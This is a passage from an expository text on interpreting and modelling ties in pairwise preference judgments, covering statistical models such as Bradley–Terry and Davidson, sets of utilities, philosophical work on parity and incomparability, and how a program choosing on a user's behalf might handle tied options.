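A judge soon notices if every tie brings five more questions, and may start naming winners to avoid them. The Dutch survey created the opposite incentive, because answering "Don't know" ended the questions. Asking some follow-ups after clear choices too can fix both problems, if it makes the survey equally long whatever the judge answers.

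An analyst with thousands of tied labels can follow up on a random sample of 100, from different judges, to estimate the share with each reason to within about 10 percentage points. For the rest, an extra button can separate "equal or too close" from "torn between them". Flanigan and Si's simulations suggest that even a report of indecision without a reason can reduce the number of questions needed to learn a person's priorities.

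## Fitting utilities under each reading of a tie

Once an analyst has chosen a reading of the judge's ties, she or a program (the learner) can estimate utilities from all the answers together. The reading determines what the learner can infer from a tie between a and b.

| Reading of the tie | What it tells the learner |
|---|---|
| Equally good | u(a) and u(b) are the same number |
| Difference too small to notice | u(a) and u(b) differ by no more than the threshold |
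| Missing knowledge | The judge is too unsure to name a winner, but the difference may still be large |
| Incomparable or on a par | Some utilities in a set favor a and others favor b |
| Vague | Some sharpened utilities favor a and others favor b, and each has a weight |
| Both options too poor | Both utilities fall below the judge's standard |
| Unwilling to take responsibility | Nothing about how a and b compare |

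Any estimate of the difference between a and b should exclude ties that mean incomparability or parity. Ties that mean equality or uncertainty need different formulas, which a small example can test.

### Five answers to fit

Suppose a judge compares jobs on pay and holiday, and the analyst has turned each into a score. Option a scores 3 for pay and 1 for holiday, so a = (3, 1), and b = (1, 3). Each has a slightly improved version: a+ = (3.2, 1) and b+ = (1, 3.2). The judge gives five answers:

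- She prefers a+ to a, and b+ to b.
- She calls a and b a tie, a+ and b a tie, and b+ and a a tie.

Nadia answered the two-sided improvement test the same way. The numbers here are simpler so that we can work out each fit by hand.

### Counting a tie as half a win

Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so that the Bradley–Terry model gives a a probability of σ(u(a) − u(b)) of beating b. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If a beats b, the answer adds log σ(u(a) − u(b)) to the total that the learner maximizes. Under the half-win rule, a tie adds

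½ log σ(u(a) − u(b)) + ½ log σ(u(b) − u(a))

A learner that updates after each answer changes the gap u(a) − u(b) in proportion to y − σ(u(a) − u(b)), where y is 1 if a wins, 0 if b wins and ½ for a tie. If the current gap is 2, the predicted chance that a wins is 88%, and a tie shrinks the gap in proportion to 0.38. Ties change the gap less as it closes, and not at all once the utilities are equal. This is the right behavior if the judge's ties mean equality.

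In the example, a and b have matching records, so the best fit gives them the same utility. It also puts a+ and b+ above them by the same amount, d. At the best fit, each option's expected number of wins equals its recorded number. Option a+ has one win and one half-win from two comparisons, so 2σ(d) = 1.5, which gives σ(d) = 0.75 and d = log 3 ≈ 1.1.

The fitted model therefore averages a clear win with a tie, giving a+ a 0.75 chance of beating a and the same chance of beating b. Both figures are wrong, because the judge prefers a+ to a outright and has no preference between a+ and b.

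The average also depends on how often the analyst asks each question. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting Bradley–Terry finds the model's closest match to the observed choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the analyst asks the two easy questions (a+ or a, b+ or b) three times as often as the others, and the judge repeats her answers, the fitted chance that a+ beats a rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The fitted chance that a+ beats b also rises, although the judge has said nothing new about that pair.

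### Leaving the ties out

An analyst who discards the ties keeps only the answers that a+ beats a and that b+ beats b. Nothing now links the a options to the b options, so she could add 100 to the utilities of both b and b+ and the model would fit just as well. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of answers a learner needs depends on two things, the connections between compared options and how decisive the answers are.

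Many programs penalize large utilities to keep the estimates stable. In the example, such a penalty would give a and b equal utilities, which would look like a finding of equality although no answer supports it. Assuming that utility is a weighted sum of pay and holiday doesn't help much either, because the two remaining answers show that more pay and more holiday are both good, but not how much holiday a given amount of pay is worth.

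Discarding ties is nevertheless common. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the usual workaround when programs learn how to behave from people's comparisons. Discarding ties does less harm in a large data set, where decisive answers about other options may connect the tied options indirectly. But it still removes the answers that show which trade-offs the judge finds hard.

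### Giving ties a probability of their own

Roger Davidson extended Bradley–Terry in 1970 by making a tie a third possible outcome. With δ = u(a) − u(b), his probabilities are:

- P(a wins) = exp(δ/2)/D
- P(b wins) = exp(−δ/2)/D
- P(tie) = ν/D

Here D = exp(δ/2) + exp(−δ/2) + ν, which makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The parameter ν measures how readily the judge reports ties, and setting it to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. If ν is 2, she ties options of equal utility half the time. With the same ν and a utility gap δ of 2, she chooses the better option 53% of the time, ties 39% of the time and chooses the worse one 7% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence both that the gap is small and that this judge often ties.

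Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 is closer to a discrimination threshold:

- P(a wins) = σ(δ − τ)
- P(b wins) = σ(−δ − τ)
- P(tie) = 1 − P(a wins) − P(b wins)

The judge has a noisy impression of the difference and names a winner only if that impression exceeds τ.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied this model to reward models, which are trained on people's comparisons to score a language model's answers. They believed they were the first to do so. They also considered judges who would have called a tie but have to choose. If those judges pick at random, each option gets half of the ties on average, as under the half-win rule, and Bradley–Terry underestimates the gaps. When the threshold τ is log 5, for example, it estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.58. The error can't exceed 0.96 at that threshold, but it can be a large part of a small gap.

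This result is sound for ties that an analyst records and then splits in half, but less secure for forced choices. If a judge who has to choose goes by her noisy impression, however slight, she picks a with probability σ(δ), and Bradley–Terry recovers the gap correctly. In the kidney pilot, people who had to choose seemed to lean toward one patient in many of the cases where others flipped a coin, so the assumption that judges pick at random is doubtful.

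The experiments don't settle how well the model describes people. Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties, so they had two language models label ties in a set of more than 160,000 pairs. Given the same question, Llama 3 found 847 ties and Qwen2 found 3,553. Correcting the estimated gaps in the original data, which had no ties, raised a small model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 53% to 60%. The researchers chose the best threshold using that same test, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

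*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) introduces two versions of direct preference optimization, one using the Davidson formula and the other the Rao–Kupper formula. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In translation and summarization, adding tied pairs made the results worse with the ordinary method but not with either new version. This is good evidence against treating tied pairs as if they had a winner, but it doesn't show why the judges tied them.

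#### Thresholds without a fixed formula

Analysts who don't want to assume that utility is a weighted sum can start from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible utility curves, as in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026). Each answer from the judge rules out some curves. A preference for a over b leaves only curves with u(a) − u(b) > τ, and a tie leaves only those where u(a) and u(b) differ by at most τ.

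In the paper's example, an imaginary woman, Alice, compares home temperatures. Her answers, 17 preferences and two ties, are enough to infer that she very probably prefers 20°C to 18°C, but not whether she can distinguish 13°C from 18°C. After 40 comparisons, the program estimates that she probably can't.

Benavoli and Azzimonti also point out that a Gaussian process can't learn that two options are exactly equal. Its prior gives zero probability to any exact tie between two utilities, so updating on one with Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. A learner that uses such a model has to treat "equally good" as "within a very small threshold".

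A threshold tie gives less information than a decisive answer, even when it is read correctly. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) reports simulations in which one measure of ranking accuracy fell by about a fifth at the largest threshold.

### Why one number per option fails

None of these formulas can fit the five answers well. If a and b have the same utility, any model whose probabilities depend only on the two utilities must assign the same probabilities to a+ against a as to a+ against b. If a+ wins with probability p, it ties with probability at most 1 − p, so the probability that it beats a and ties with b is at most p(1 − p), which is never more than ¼. The same bound holds for b+, so the five answers together have a probability of at most 1/16, or about 6%.

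Davidson's model approaches this limit as ν and the gap grow together. It then predicts that a+ wins half the time and ties half the time against either a or b. A strict threshold fails even if u(a) and u(b) differ, because no single threshold can fit a two-sided tie.

A single utility can still fit the five answers if the model also accounts for how different the options are, as the models that He and Natenzon study do. So the answers are evidence against the usual formulas, but they don't prove that the judge has several utilities.

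### Modeling missing knowledge

Suppose the judge, like Nadia earlier, names a winner only if she is 90% sure. If her estimate of the difference between two jobs has standard deviation s, she reports a tie whenever that estimate is within 1.28s of zero.

If the jobs are equally good and she starts with no leaning either way, she ties them 80% of the time. If one is better by one standard deviation, s, she ties them 60% of the time, and if it is better by 2s, 24% of the time. A tie is only about 1.3 times as likely when the jobs are equal as when one is better by s. Unless s is small, the learner finds out little about the jobs from a tie.

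The learner can infer from a tie how uncertain the judge must at least be. Suppose her best guess is that pay and holiday count equally, so that a+ is worth 2.1 and b is worth 2. For her to tie them, her uncertainty about the difference must have a standard deviation of at least 0.1/1.28, or about 0.08. If the fact she is missing affects b and b+ equally, a model should add the same unknown amount to every b option instead of separate noise to each comparison. When the judge later learns that fact, the analyst should replace her old tie with her new answer, not average the two.

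### Representing the judge by a set of utilities

If the judge ties a and b because neither is better and they aren't equally good, a set of utilities, U, can represent her preferences:

a ≿ b if and only if u(a) ≥ u(b) for every u in U

She strictly prefers a to b if every utility in the set ranks a at least as high as b and at least one ranks it higher. If all of them rank a and b equally, she is indifferent. If some rank a higher and others rank b higher, the pair is unranked.

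The rule comes from work on utility theory without completeness. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a single utility can agree with all of a person's strict preferences between lotteries. But that utility also assigns numbers to lotteries she doesn't rank against each other, so it can't show which pairs she leaves unranked. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utilities can show this, if her preferences meet the other standard conditions.

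*Partial representations of orderings* (2024) describes a stricter version, named after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, in which every utility in the set must agree with every strict preference. For example, a utility that counts only holiday ranks a+ and a equally. The stricter version excludes that utility, while the ordinary rule allows it as long as another utility in the set ranks a+ higher.

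#### Which weights fit the example

Suppose each utility in the set is a weighted sum, with weight w on pay and 1 − w on holiday:

u(x₁, x₂) = w × x₁ + (1 − w) × x₂

| Option | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 1) | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| a+ = (3.2, 1) | 1.66 | 2.10 | 2.54 |
| b = (1, 3) | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| b+ = (1, 3.2) | 2.54 | 2.10 | 1.66 |

In every column, a+ is worth more than a and b+ is worth more than b. At a weight of 0.3, b and b+ are both worth more than a and a+, while at 0.7, a and a+ are both worth more than b and b+. So the weights from 0.3 to 0.7 reproduce all five answers. The two end weights are enough, because if both favor the same option, every weight between them does too.

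Other ranges also work. Option a+ is better than b when 1 + 2.2w > 3 − 2w, that is, when w is above 0.476. The judge ties them, so the set must contain a weight below 0.476. Option b+ is better than a when w is below 0.524, so her tie between b+ and a requires a weight above 0.524. Her tie between a and b adds no further requirement.

Decisive answers limit the range of possible weights. If the judge prefers (5, 1) to b, then 1 + 4w > 3 − 2w for every weight w in the set, so every weight must be above 0.333. That excludes 0.3, which was compatible with the first five answers. If she also prefers (1, 5) to a, every weight must be below 0.667.

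A decisive answer narrows the range, while a tie widens it. The answers so far place the lower end between 0.333 and 0.476. To narrow this down, the analyst can ask the judge to compare (4, 1) with b, which are equally good at a weight of 0.4. If she picks (4, 1), the lower end is at least 0.4. If she reports a tie, the lower end is below 0.4.

With this update, one careless tie can permanently widen the range of weights. If the judge ties (5, 1) with b out of habit, the learner must include a weight below 0.333, no matter how decisive her other answers are. Analysts should allow for error, as they do with Bradley–Terry.

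#### The judge's set and the learner's set

Learners also keep sets of utilities when they have too few answers to identify a single one. In *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022), the learner keeps every utility that fits the answers so far and draws only the conclusions that all of them support. If the judge has told it only that she prefers a+ to a and b+ to b, any weight between 0 and 1 fits, so the learner leaves a and b unranked. But the judge may have a definite weight, such as 0.6, that she hasn't yet revealed.

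If the judge has one definite weight, more answers should shrink the learner's set of possible weights toward it. If she has a range of weights, the learner should become more certain of the range's endpoints, but the range itself should remain. An analyst who mistakes a range for a single weight may keep asking about a and b, hoping to resolve the tie.

### Does the set represent parity?

The rule classes a pair as unranked whether the options are on a par or incomparable. The two cases differ in what the utilities stand for. On Rabinowicz's account of parity, each utility in the set can stand for a permissible preference. A follower of Raz can accept the same set and say that it records two values with no common measure. If the options are incomparable in Rabinowicz's sense, none of the utilities stands for a permissible preference, and the set only records which pairs the judge ranks.

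The width of the range shows whether the judge can trade pay against holiday. If the weights run from 0 to 1, no raise can make up for less holiday, because pay doesn't count at a weight of 0. If the range excludes 0 and 1, she can trade them. Chang and Raz can both accept that she can, so this doesn't settle their dispute.

A set of utilities can also represent Chang's three juices and their mixtures, which no set of ranges could. It takes three utilities, each favoring a different juice:

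| Drink | First utility | Second utility | Third utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Orange | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Pineapple | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Apple and pineapple | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The mixture beats apple and pineapple on every utility but loses to orange on the second utility. The other two mixtures follow the same pattern.

Two utilities would not be enough. If no juice beats another, the two utilities must rank the three in opposite orders, so the same juice comes in the middle on both. A mixture of the other two would then have to beat that middle juice on both utilities. An analyst who fits exactly two utilities can therefore miss part of what Chang means by parity.

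### Putting weights on sharpened utilities

If the comparison is vague, each value of w can stand for one sharpening of "better job", meaning one way to make the phrase precise. A job is then definitely better only if it is better under every sharpening, which is the same rule as for sets. An analyst can also give each sharpening a share of the total weight to show how close a comparison is to being settled.

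Suppose the judge spreads the weight evenly over values of w from 0.3 to 0.7. Option a+ is better than a on all of the weight and better than b on 56% of it, and (5, 1) is better than b on 92%. If she names a winner whenever one option is better on at least 90% of the weight, she gives the five original answers and also prefers (5, 1) to b. If she has to choose between a+ and b, she might choose a+ about 56% of the time.

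A single utility that counts pay and holiday equally can produce nearly the same percentages without vagueness, if dissimilar options are harder to compare, as in He and Natenzon's models. With a suitable amount of noise, the judge picks a+ over a almost always, a+ over b 58% of the time and (5, 1) over b 91% of the time. It would take thousands of answers to tell these figures from the earlier ones, so the choice between the two models has to rest on other evidence, such as whether she says there is anything left to find out.

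Two-option questions have a related limit. When the weight on pay rises, a and a+ both become more valuable, so their utilities are correlated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices alone can't reveal such correlations in a probit model, a standard model with normally distributed utilities. It recommends asking people to pick the best of three. Assuming that utility is a weighted sum of known attributes supplies some information about the correlations, but the answers alone may not show whether that assumption is right.

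### Learning a set from real answers

With two attributes, the learner only has to find the two ends of a range. With more attributes, or without the assumption of a weighted sum, it needs a probability for every answer. Benavoli and Azzimonti give one for a judge with several utilities. For two utilities, u₁ and u₂, it is

P(a wins) = Φ((u₁(a) − u₁(b))/s) × Φ((u₂(a) − u₂(b))/s)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and s is the amount of noise. The chance that b wins has the same form with a and b exchanged. What remains is the chance of a tie, which Benavoli and Azzimonti call a conflict.

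The weights 0.3 and 0.7 supply two utilities for the example. If s is 0.03, the predictions are much better than those of the one-number models:

| Comparison | The judge's answer | Half-win Bradley–Terry | Davidson, at its best fit | Two utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a+ and a | a+ | a+ wins 75% | a+ wins 50%, tie 50% | a+ wins 98%, tie 2% |
| a+ and b | Tie | a+ wins 75% | a+ wins 50%, tie 50% | Tie, almost 100% |
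| a and b | Tie | Each wins 50% | Tie, almost 100% | Tie, almost 100% |

The comparisons with b+ mirror those with a+. The two-utility model gives the five answers together a probability of about 95%, while Davidson's model can give them no more than 6%.

However, the formula predicts conflicts even when the utilities don't disagree. If two options have the same value on both utilities, each has a ¼ chance of winning, and the model predicts a conflict half the time. With three utilities, it predicts a conflict three-quarters of the time. If the judge also ties options because they are equal or very close, the learner needs a separate outcome for those ties.

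Drago and colleagues provide one by letting the judge give four answers: a is better, b is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. With two utilities, and with δ₁ and δ₂ for the differences between a and b on each, the four answers get these scores:

- a is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- b is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Equivalent: α
- Incomparable: c × |δ₁ − δ₂| + β

The chance of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The numbers α and β represent how readily the judge gives the last two answers, and c represents how sensitive she is to conflict. With one utility and no incomparable answers, the model reduces to Davidson's.

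In the example, let each point of pay add 50 to the first utility and each point of holiday add 50 to the second. Set α to 1, β to 0 and c to 0.2. For a+ and a, δ₁ is 10 and δ₂ is 0. "Better" then scores 5, "incomparable" 2 and "equivalent" 1, so a+ wins about 94% of the time. For a+ and b, δ₁ is 110 and δ₂ is −100. "Better" still scores 5, but "incomparable" scores 42, so a tie is almost certain. The gain of 0.2 in pay adds the same amount to the score for "better" in both comparisons, but in the second the conflict between pay and holiday outweighs it.

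#### Learning from what people keep

Some data sets record which options a person keeps from a menu, such as the products a shopper shortlists. As with the gift cards in Gerasimou's experiment, a person who keeps both a and b may be indifferent between them or have no ranking of them, and a learner has to assume one or the other.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) assumes that the chooser has no ranking of tied options and uses Gaussian processes to learn two hidden utilities from simulated choices among numbers. The simulated chooser takes 6.8 over 2.8, because 6.8 is higher on both utilities, but keeps both 5.2 and 6.8, because each is higher on one utility. The program recovers curves that explain the choices and show which options are higher on each utility, but not by how much. Because the simulated chooser follows exactly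 the rule that the program assumes, the results test the method but are not evidence about people.

An analyst can learn more from menus of three than from pairs. She could add a compromise, (1.9, 1.9), to a and b. The compromise is worth 1.9 at every weight, and the better of a and b is always worth at least 2, so the compromise is never best. But a is worth only 1.6 at one end of the range and b only 1.6 at the other, so neither beats the compromise at every weight. A judge who rejects an option only if another beats it at every weight will keep the compromise, while one who keeps only options that are best at some weight will drop it. Both judges would give the same answers about every pair, so an analyst who asks only about pairs can't tell them apart.

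### How much more data a set needs

When the judge prefers a+ to a, both utilities should favor a+. When she calls a and b incomparable, the utilities should disagree, but her answer doesn't show which of them favors a. Drago and colleagues prove that, because of this ambiguity, no model with two or more utilities has a *convex* fitting problem if it behaves sensibly in extreme cases. In a convex problem, any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall. Without convexity, a program can settle on a poor solution, and more data may not help it find a better one. With exactly two utilities, a program can find the best solution by solving many convex problems and comparing the results. Whether an efficient method exists for three is an open question.

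The analyst also needs more varied comparisons. To learn a single utility from k attributes, she needs differences between options in k independent directions. To learn a set in Drago and colleagues' model, she needs at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences, which raises the minimum from 2 to 3 for two attributes and from 10 to 55 for ten. The judge must also see differences that point the same way but vary in size, so that the learner can separate the judge's general readiness to say "incomparable" from her reaction to conflict. The five answers include no such differences. Asking her to compare (3.4, 1) with a would supply one, because (3.4, 1) improves on a by twice as much as a+ does.

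They also prove an upper limit on the error in the predicted answers, which is proportional to

d^(3/2) × k/√N

for d utilities, k attributes and N answers. To keep the same guarantee when moving from two utilities to three, the analyst would need about 3.4 times as many answers, and doubling the number of attributes would require four times as many. These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, so a real survey might need far fewer.

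However many answers the analyst collects, the learner can't fully recover the utilities. It can recover their sum. If there are two utilities, it can also recover each one, but not which is which or how large the conflict between them is. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities predict exactly the same answers. In the juice example, which needs three, the learner could predict every comparison without knowing what the three utilities are. Drago and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows in advance how many utilities there are, which is hard to know for something like a career.

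Other judges' answers don't fit any set of utilities for individual options. Someone allocating kidneys may want young and old patients to receive them equally often overall, so her answer about one pair depends on what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si show that even the strongest priorities of this kind can't be detected from separate pairwise comparisons.

In many data sets, using a set of utilities may improve predictions very little. The one-number models failed in the example because the judge had compared a, b and improved versions of both. Ordinary data rarely include such near-copies, and without them Davidson's model may predict new answers just as well while estimating far fewer numbers. An analyst who suspects that the ties mean more than closeness can test this by adding some improved versions to the survey, fitting the models without the answers about them, and checking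 which model predicts those answers better.

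## Acting when the learned values leave a tie

Suppose Nadia goes away for a month and leaves a program to answer job offers for her. The program has learned her utilities, but they favor neither the school job nor the freight job, and both employers want a decision. What the program may do depends on why the jobs are tied.

If the jobs are equally good, it can toss a coin, take whichever offer came first, or use any other method. If they differ by less than Nadia can notice, picking the worse one leaves her worse off by at most her discrimination threshold.

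If Nadia lacks knowledge, paying for information may be worthwhile. In the earlier example, she thought each job equally likely to be better, and her uncertainty about the difference had a standard deviation of $1,250. Learning which job is better before choosing would gain her about 0.4 × $1,250, or $500 a year, on average. A trial week that settled the question would be worth up to $500 for a one-year job. Once the freight job pays $63,800, she is already 93% sure that it is better, and the same information is worth only about $40.

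### Optimizing and maximizing

The economist Amartya Sen contrasted two rules for choosing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- *Optimizing*: choose an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative.
- *Maximizing*: choose an option only if no alternative is better.

Optimizing and maximizing agree if every pair of options is either ranked or equally good. But suppose Nadia has three offers: the school job at $54,000, the freight job at $62,000 and the freight job at $62,600. If the school job is incommensurable with both freight jobs, optimizing permits none of the three, because none is at least as good as both of the others. Maximizing rules out only the $62,000 freight job and permits either of the other two.

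Raz holds that a person may take either of two incomparable options, which is consistent with maximizing. Chang holds that a justified choice needs a positive comparison between the options, and she counts parity as one. Her view is called *comparativism*.

| Rule | Two equally good options | Two options on a par | Two incomparable options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing | May choose either | May choose neither | May choose neither |
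| Comparativism | May choose either | May choose either | May choose neither |
| Maximizing | May choose either | May choose either | May choose either |

If the comparison is vague, it may also be vague which job Nadia is justified in taking. Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that an option can be worth choosing just because it is good enough, even if something else is better.

Maximizing is the most practical of the three rules for a program that has to answer the employers. If the program turned down two good jobs because neither beats the other, Nadia would be worse off than if it accepted either one. A comparativist can reply that few options are really incomparable, but the program usually can't tell which ones are.

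### Committing to one option

Maximizing permits Nadia to take either job but gives her no reason to stay in the one she takes. Chang thinks Nadia can create such a reason. Chang distinguishes *given reasons*, such as the school's long holidays, from *will-based reasons*, which a person creates by committing to something. If the jobs are on a par, the given reasons don't settle the choice, so Nadia can give herself a reason to keep the school job by committing to it.

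If Nadia can create a reason by an act of will, it seems she can also cancel it, which is a difficulty for Chang's view. But the view fits how people talk about careers and marriages, where a commitment seems to count for something even if another choice would have been just as reasonable.

Whether or not commitments create reasons, they affect what a learner should infer. After committing to the school job, Nadia may consistently choose it over freight jobs that she used to tie with it. A learner that attributes this to a stronger preference for long holidays will wrongly predict that she now wants them in every other job too. It should record the commitment separately, for example as a bonus for the job she already has.

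### Switching until you are worse off

Maximizing causes problems when choices come one after another. Nadia's two choices in the earlier example, which left her earning $600 less, can be extended into a cycle. She judges each pair in the first three steps to be tied.

1. She takes the school job at $54,000 over the freight job at $62,600.
2. She leaves it for the freight job at $62,000.
3. She leaves that for the school job, which now pays $53,400.
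4. She pays $100 to get the school job back at $54,000, which is clearly better than $53,400.

No step gave her a job worse than the one she left, but she is now back in the job she chose in step 1 and has $100 less. She could repeat the last three steps until she ran out of money. Chang points out that this can't happen with equally good options, because swapping them any number of times leaves her with something as good as what she started with.

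One reply is that constant switching defeats the point of either career. A teacher who leaves every few months never becomes a good teacher, and if both careers are better than no career, the reasons for choosing either also count against endless switching. Nadia may also come to value the job she has chosen, so that the case for the other appeals to her less. This reply is convincing for careers but not for things people can swap without loss, such as concert tickets. A program that trades tickets for someone could repeat the cycle many times in a minute.

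Broome doubts that choosing always adds value in this way. He suggests that when Nadia chooses the school job over the $62,600 freight job, she also chooses it over every worse freight job, so she has already decided against the one at $62,000. She may change her mind, but then she has to disown her first choice. Broome doesn't think it irrational for her to end up worse off than she could have been, but it would be puzzling for her to endorse both choices at the same time.

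Chang similarly holds that choosing one of two options on a par can rule out some later choices. This distinguishes parity from equality, because a person may choose either of two equal options regardless of her earlier choices.

A program can follow this restriction by keeping a list of the offers it has turned down and refusing anything worse than an offer on the list. It would then refuse the $62,000 freight job in step 2. As long as Nadia's preferences stay the same, it will never hold a job worse than one it turned down. If she changes her mind, she should be able to disown the earlier choices by clearing the list.

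### Two sealed envelopes

Ties also cause problems when the outcome depends on chance. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes someone who, like Nadia, has no preference between two things, even if either is slightly improved. In Hare's best-known example, which *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* retells, a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes holds a ski holiday and which holds a beach holiday.

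Suppose an agency does the same with Nadia's jobs, using two sealed envelopes, and adds a $600 raise to whichever job is in the left one.

| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left (act X) | Freight at $62,600 | School at $54,600 |
| Right (act Y) | School at $54,000 | Freight at $62,000 |

Hare thinks she should take the left envelope. Before she knows how the coin landed, each envelope has an even chance of holding either job, so any reason to take the right one is equally a reason to take the left. The raise is an additional reason to take the left.

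A set of utilities supports the same choice. If a week's holiday is worth $800, the left envelope leaves her $2,200 better off than the right on heads and $1,000 worse off on tails. If a week is worth $1,200, she is $1,000 worse off on heads and $2,200 better off on tails. The average gain is $600 whatever a week is worth.

But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between the freight job at $62,600 and the school job at $54,000, which Nadia ties. If it landed tails, she also ties the two jobs. So she already knows that neither envelope will get her a job she prefers to the one in the other.

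Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, concludes that an agent may take either option. In her example, you want to deliver a donation to a meal program or an arts program, which are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you don't remember which is which. If you drive east, you can also give a lift to a man with a heavy suitcase. Schoenfield argues that we care about expected value only as a means to value. If you are certain that neither direction will lead to a better outcome, a theory that requires you to drive east requires something other than the pursuit of value.

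Schoenfield also questions how Hare counts the reasons. If your reason for driving west is to help whichever program is in the west, it isn't a reason for driving east. Schoenfield suggests that driving east seems obligatory because we usually can't rule out that the two outcomes are equally good or that one is better, and in those cases you should choose based on the lift.

#### A reply from stochastic dominance

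In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend choosing the left envelope. They hold that a person should prefer one gamble to another if both offer the same chances but she prefers the first gamble's outcomes. Nadia has a one-in-two chance of each job with either envelope, and she prefers each job with the raise.

They first consider whether Nadia may adopt the attitude of her later self, who will know how the coin landed and prefer neither job. Suppose instead that both envelopes contain the freight job. One includes a $600 raise if the coin landed heads, and the other includes the same raise if it landed tails. Nadia knows that her later self will prefer one envelope, but for now she should be indifferent. So she can't adopt every attitude she knows she will have.

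Francis and Gustafsson agree that only outcomes ultimately matter, but look at the separate considerations in favor of each outcome. Compared with the right envelope, the left gives Nadia eight fewer weeks of holiday on heads and eight more on tails, so holidays favor neither envelope. The left pays $8,600 more on heads and $7,400 less on tails, so pay favors the left. Nothing she cares about favors the right envelope overall.

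They also argue directly that swapping two jobs between equally likely outcomes makes no difference, even if the jobs are incommensurable. A warehouse job might offer Nadia less pay and less holiday than either the freight job or the school job. If a fair coin decides between the freight and warehouse jobs, it shouldn't matter which side brings which job. The same is true of the school and warehouse jobs. The argument then uses four lotteries, each with three equally likely results.

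| Lottery | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Freight | School | Warehouse |
| Second | Warehouse | School | Freight |
| Third | School | Warehouse | Freight |
| Fourth | School | Freight | Warehouse |

Each lottery after the first is the previous one with the warehouse job and one of the other two jobs swapped. By the *Sure-Thing Principle*, Nadia can ignore any result that two lotteries share, so she should be indifferent between each lottery and the next. By transitivity, she should then be indifferent between the first and the fourth, which differ only in that the freight and school jobs have changed places.

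Nadia can therefore swap the two jobs in the right envelope without making it better or worse. It would then hold the freight job at $62,000 if the coin landed heads and the school job at $54,000 if it landed tails. The left envelope pays $600 more either way, so it is better.

Someone who agrees with Schoenfield can resist this argument only by rejecting transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the claim about the warehouse job. The Sure-Thing Principle is the most likely candidate, since some already reject it for forbidding a pattern of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953. But that principle seems a lot to give up just to be permitted to refuse a free raise.

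A program doesn't need to settle the dispute. Hare, Francis and Gustafsson think Nadia must take the left envelope, and Schoenfield thinks she may, so nobody in this debate would object if the program took it. The program may also have misread her tie. If the jobs are in fact equally good, or one is better but she doesn't know which, the left envelope is the right choice.

#### Ignoring the tied outcomes

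Francis and Gustafsson show that if the program ignores outcomes that tie and decides by the rest, it can rank its options in a circle. The columns below are equally likely.

| Offer | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Freight at $62,600 | School | Freight at $62,000 |
| B | Freight at $62,000 | Freight at $62,600 | School |
| C | School | Freight at $62,000 | Freight at $62,600 |

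A and B tie on every result except the first, which favors A. In the same way, the second result favors B over C, and the third favors C over A. The program would therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although all three offers give the same chances of the same jobs.

### Picking, asking or waiting

If two job offers tie on Nadia's utilities, the program can pick one at random, ask her, or keep both open. The table gives a reasonable default for each possible meaning of the tie.

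| Reading of the tie | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| Equally good, or too close to notice | Pick either |
| Missing knowledge | Get the information if it is worth the cost; otherwise use the best estimate |
| On a par, incomparable or vague | Ask her if the choice matters a lot; otherwise pick one and stick to it |
| Both options too poor | Take neither if she can afford to, and look for others |
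| Unwilling to take responsibility | Use her ranking if she gave one, unless she thinks that chance is fairer |

Before picking at random, the program should remove every option that is worse than another on offer. It should also check whether a compromise is better than a random choice between the other options. In an example from Francis and Gustafsson, a new employee can take $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts should prefer the first package to the toss, even if she can't rank that package against either of the other two.

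Once the program has picked an option, it should keep to that choice. If it tosses a new coin whenever an offer arrives, it may make the same series of swaps that cost Nadia $100.

Asking Nadia makes most sense for large decisions. On Chang's view, a commitment has to come from Nadia's own will, so a program that picks the school job for her doesn't give her a reason to stay in it. The program shouldn't ask her again which job is better, because she has already said that neither is. It could tell her that her priorities don't settle the matter and ask which job she wants to commit to. For small decisions, such as choosing between two brands of coffee, the interruption is probably worse for her than a bad pick would be.

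Keeping both offers open is useful if Nadia will soon know more. For example, if a friend who works at the school will call next week, waiting a week could be worth much of the $500 calculated above. But if the jobs are on a par, she will probably face the same tie next week, unless she uses the time to decide what to commit to.

### Language models that settle the question themselves

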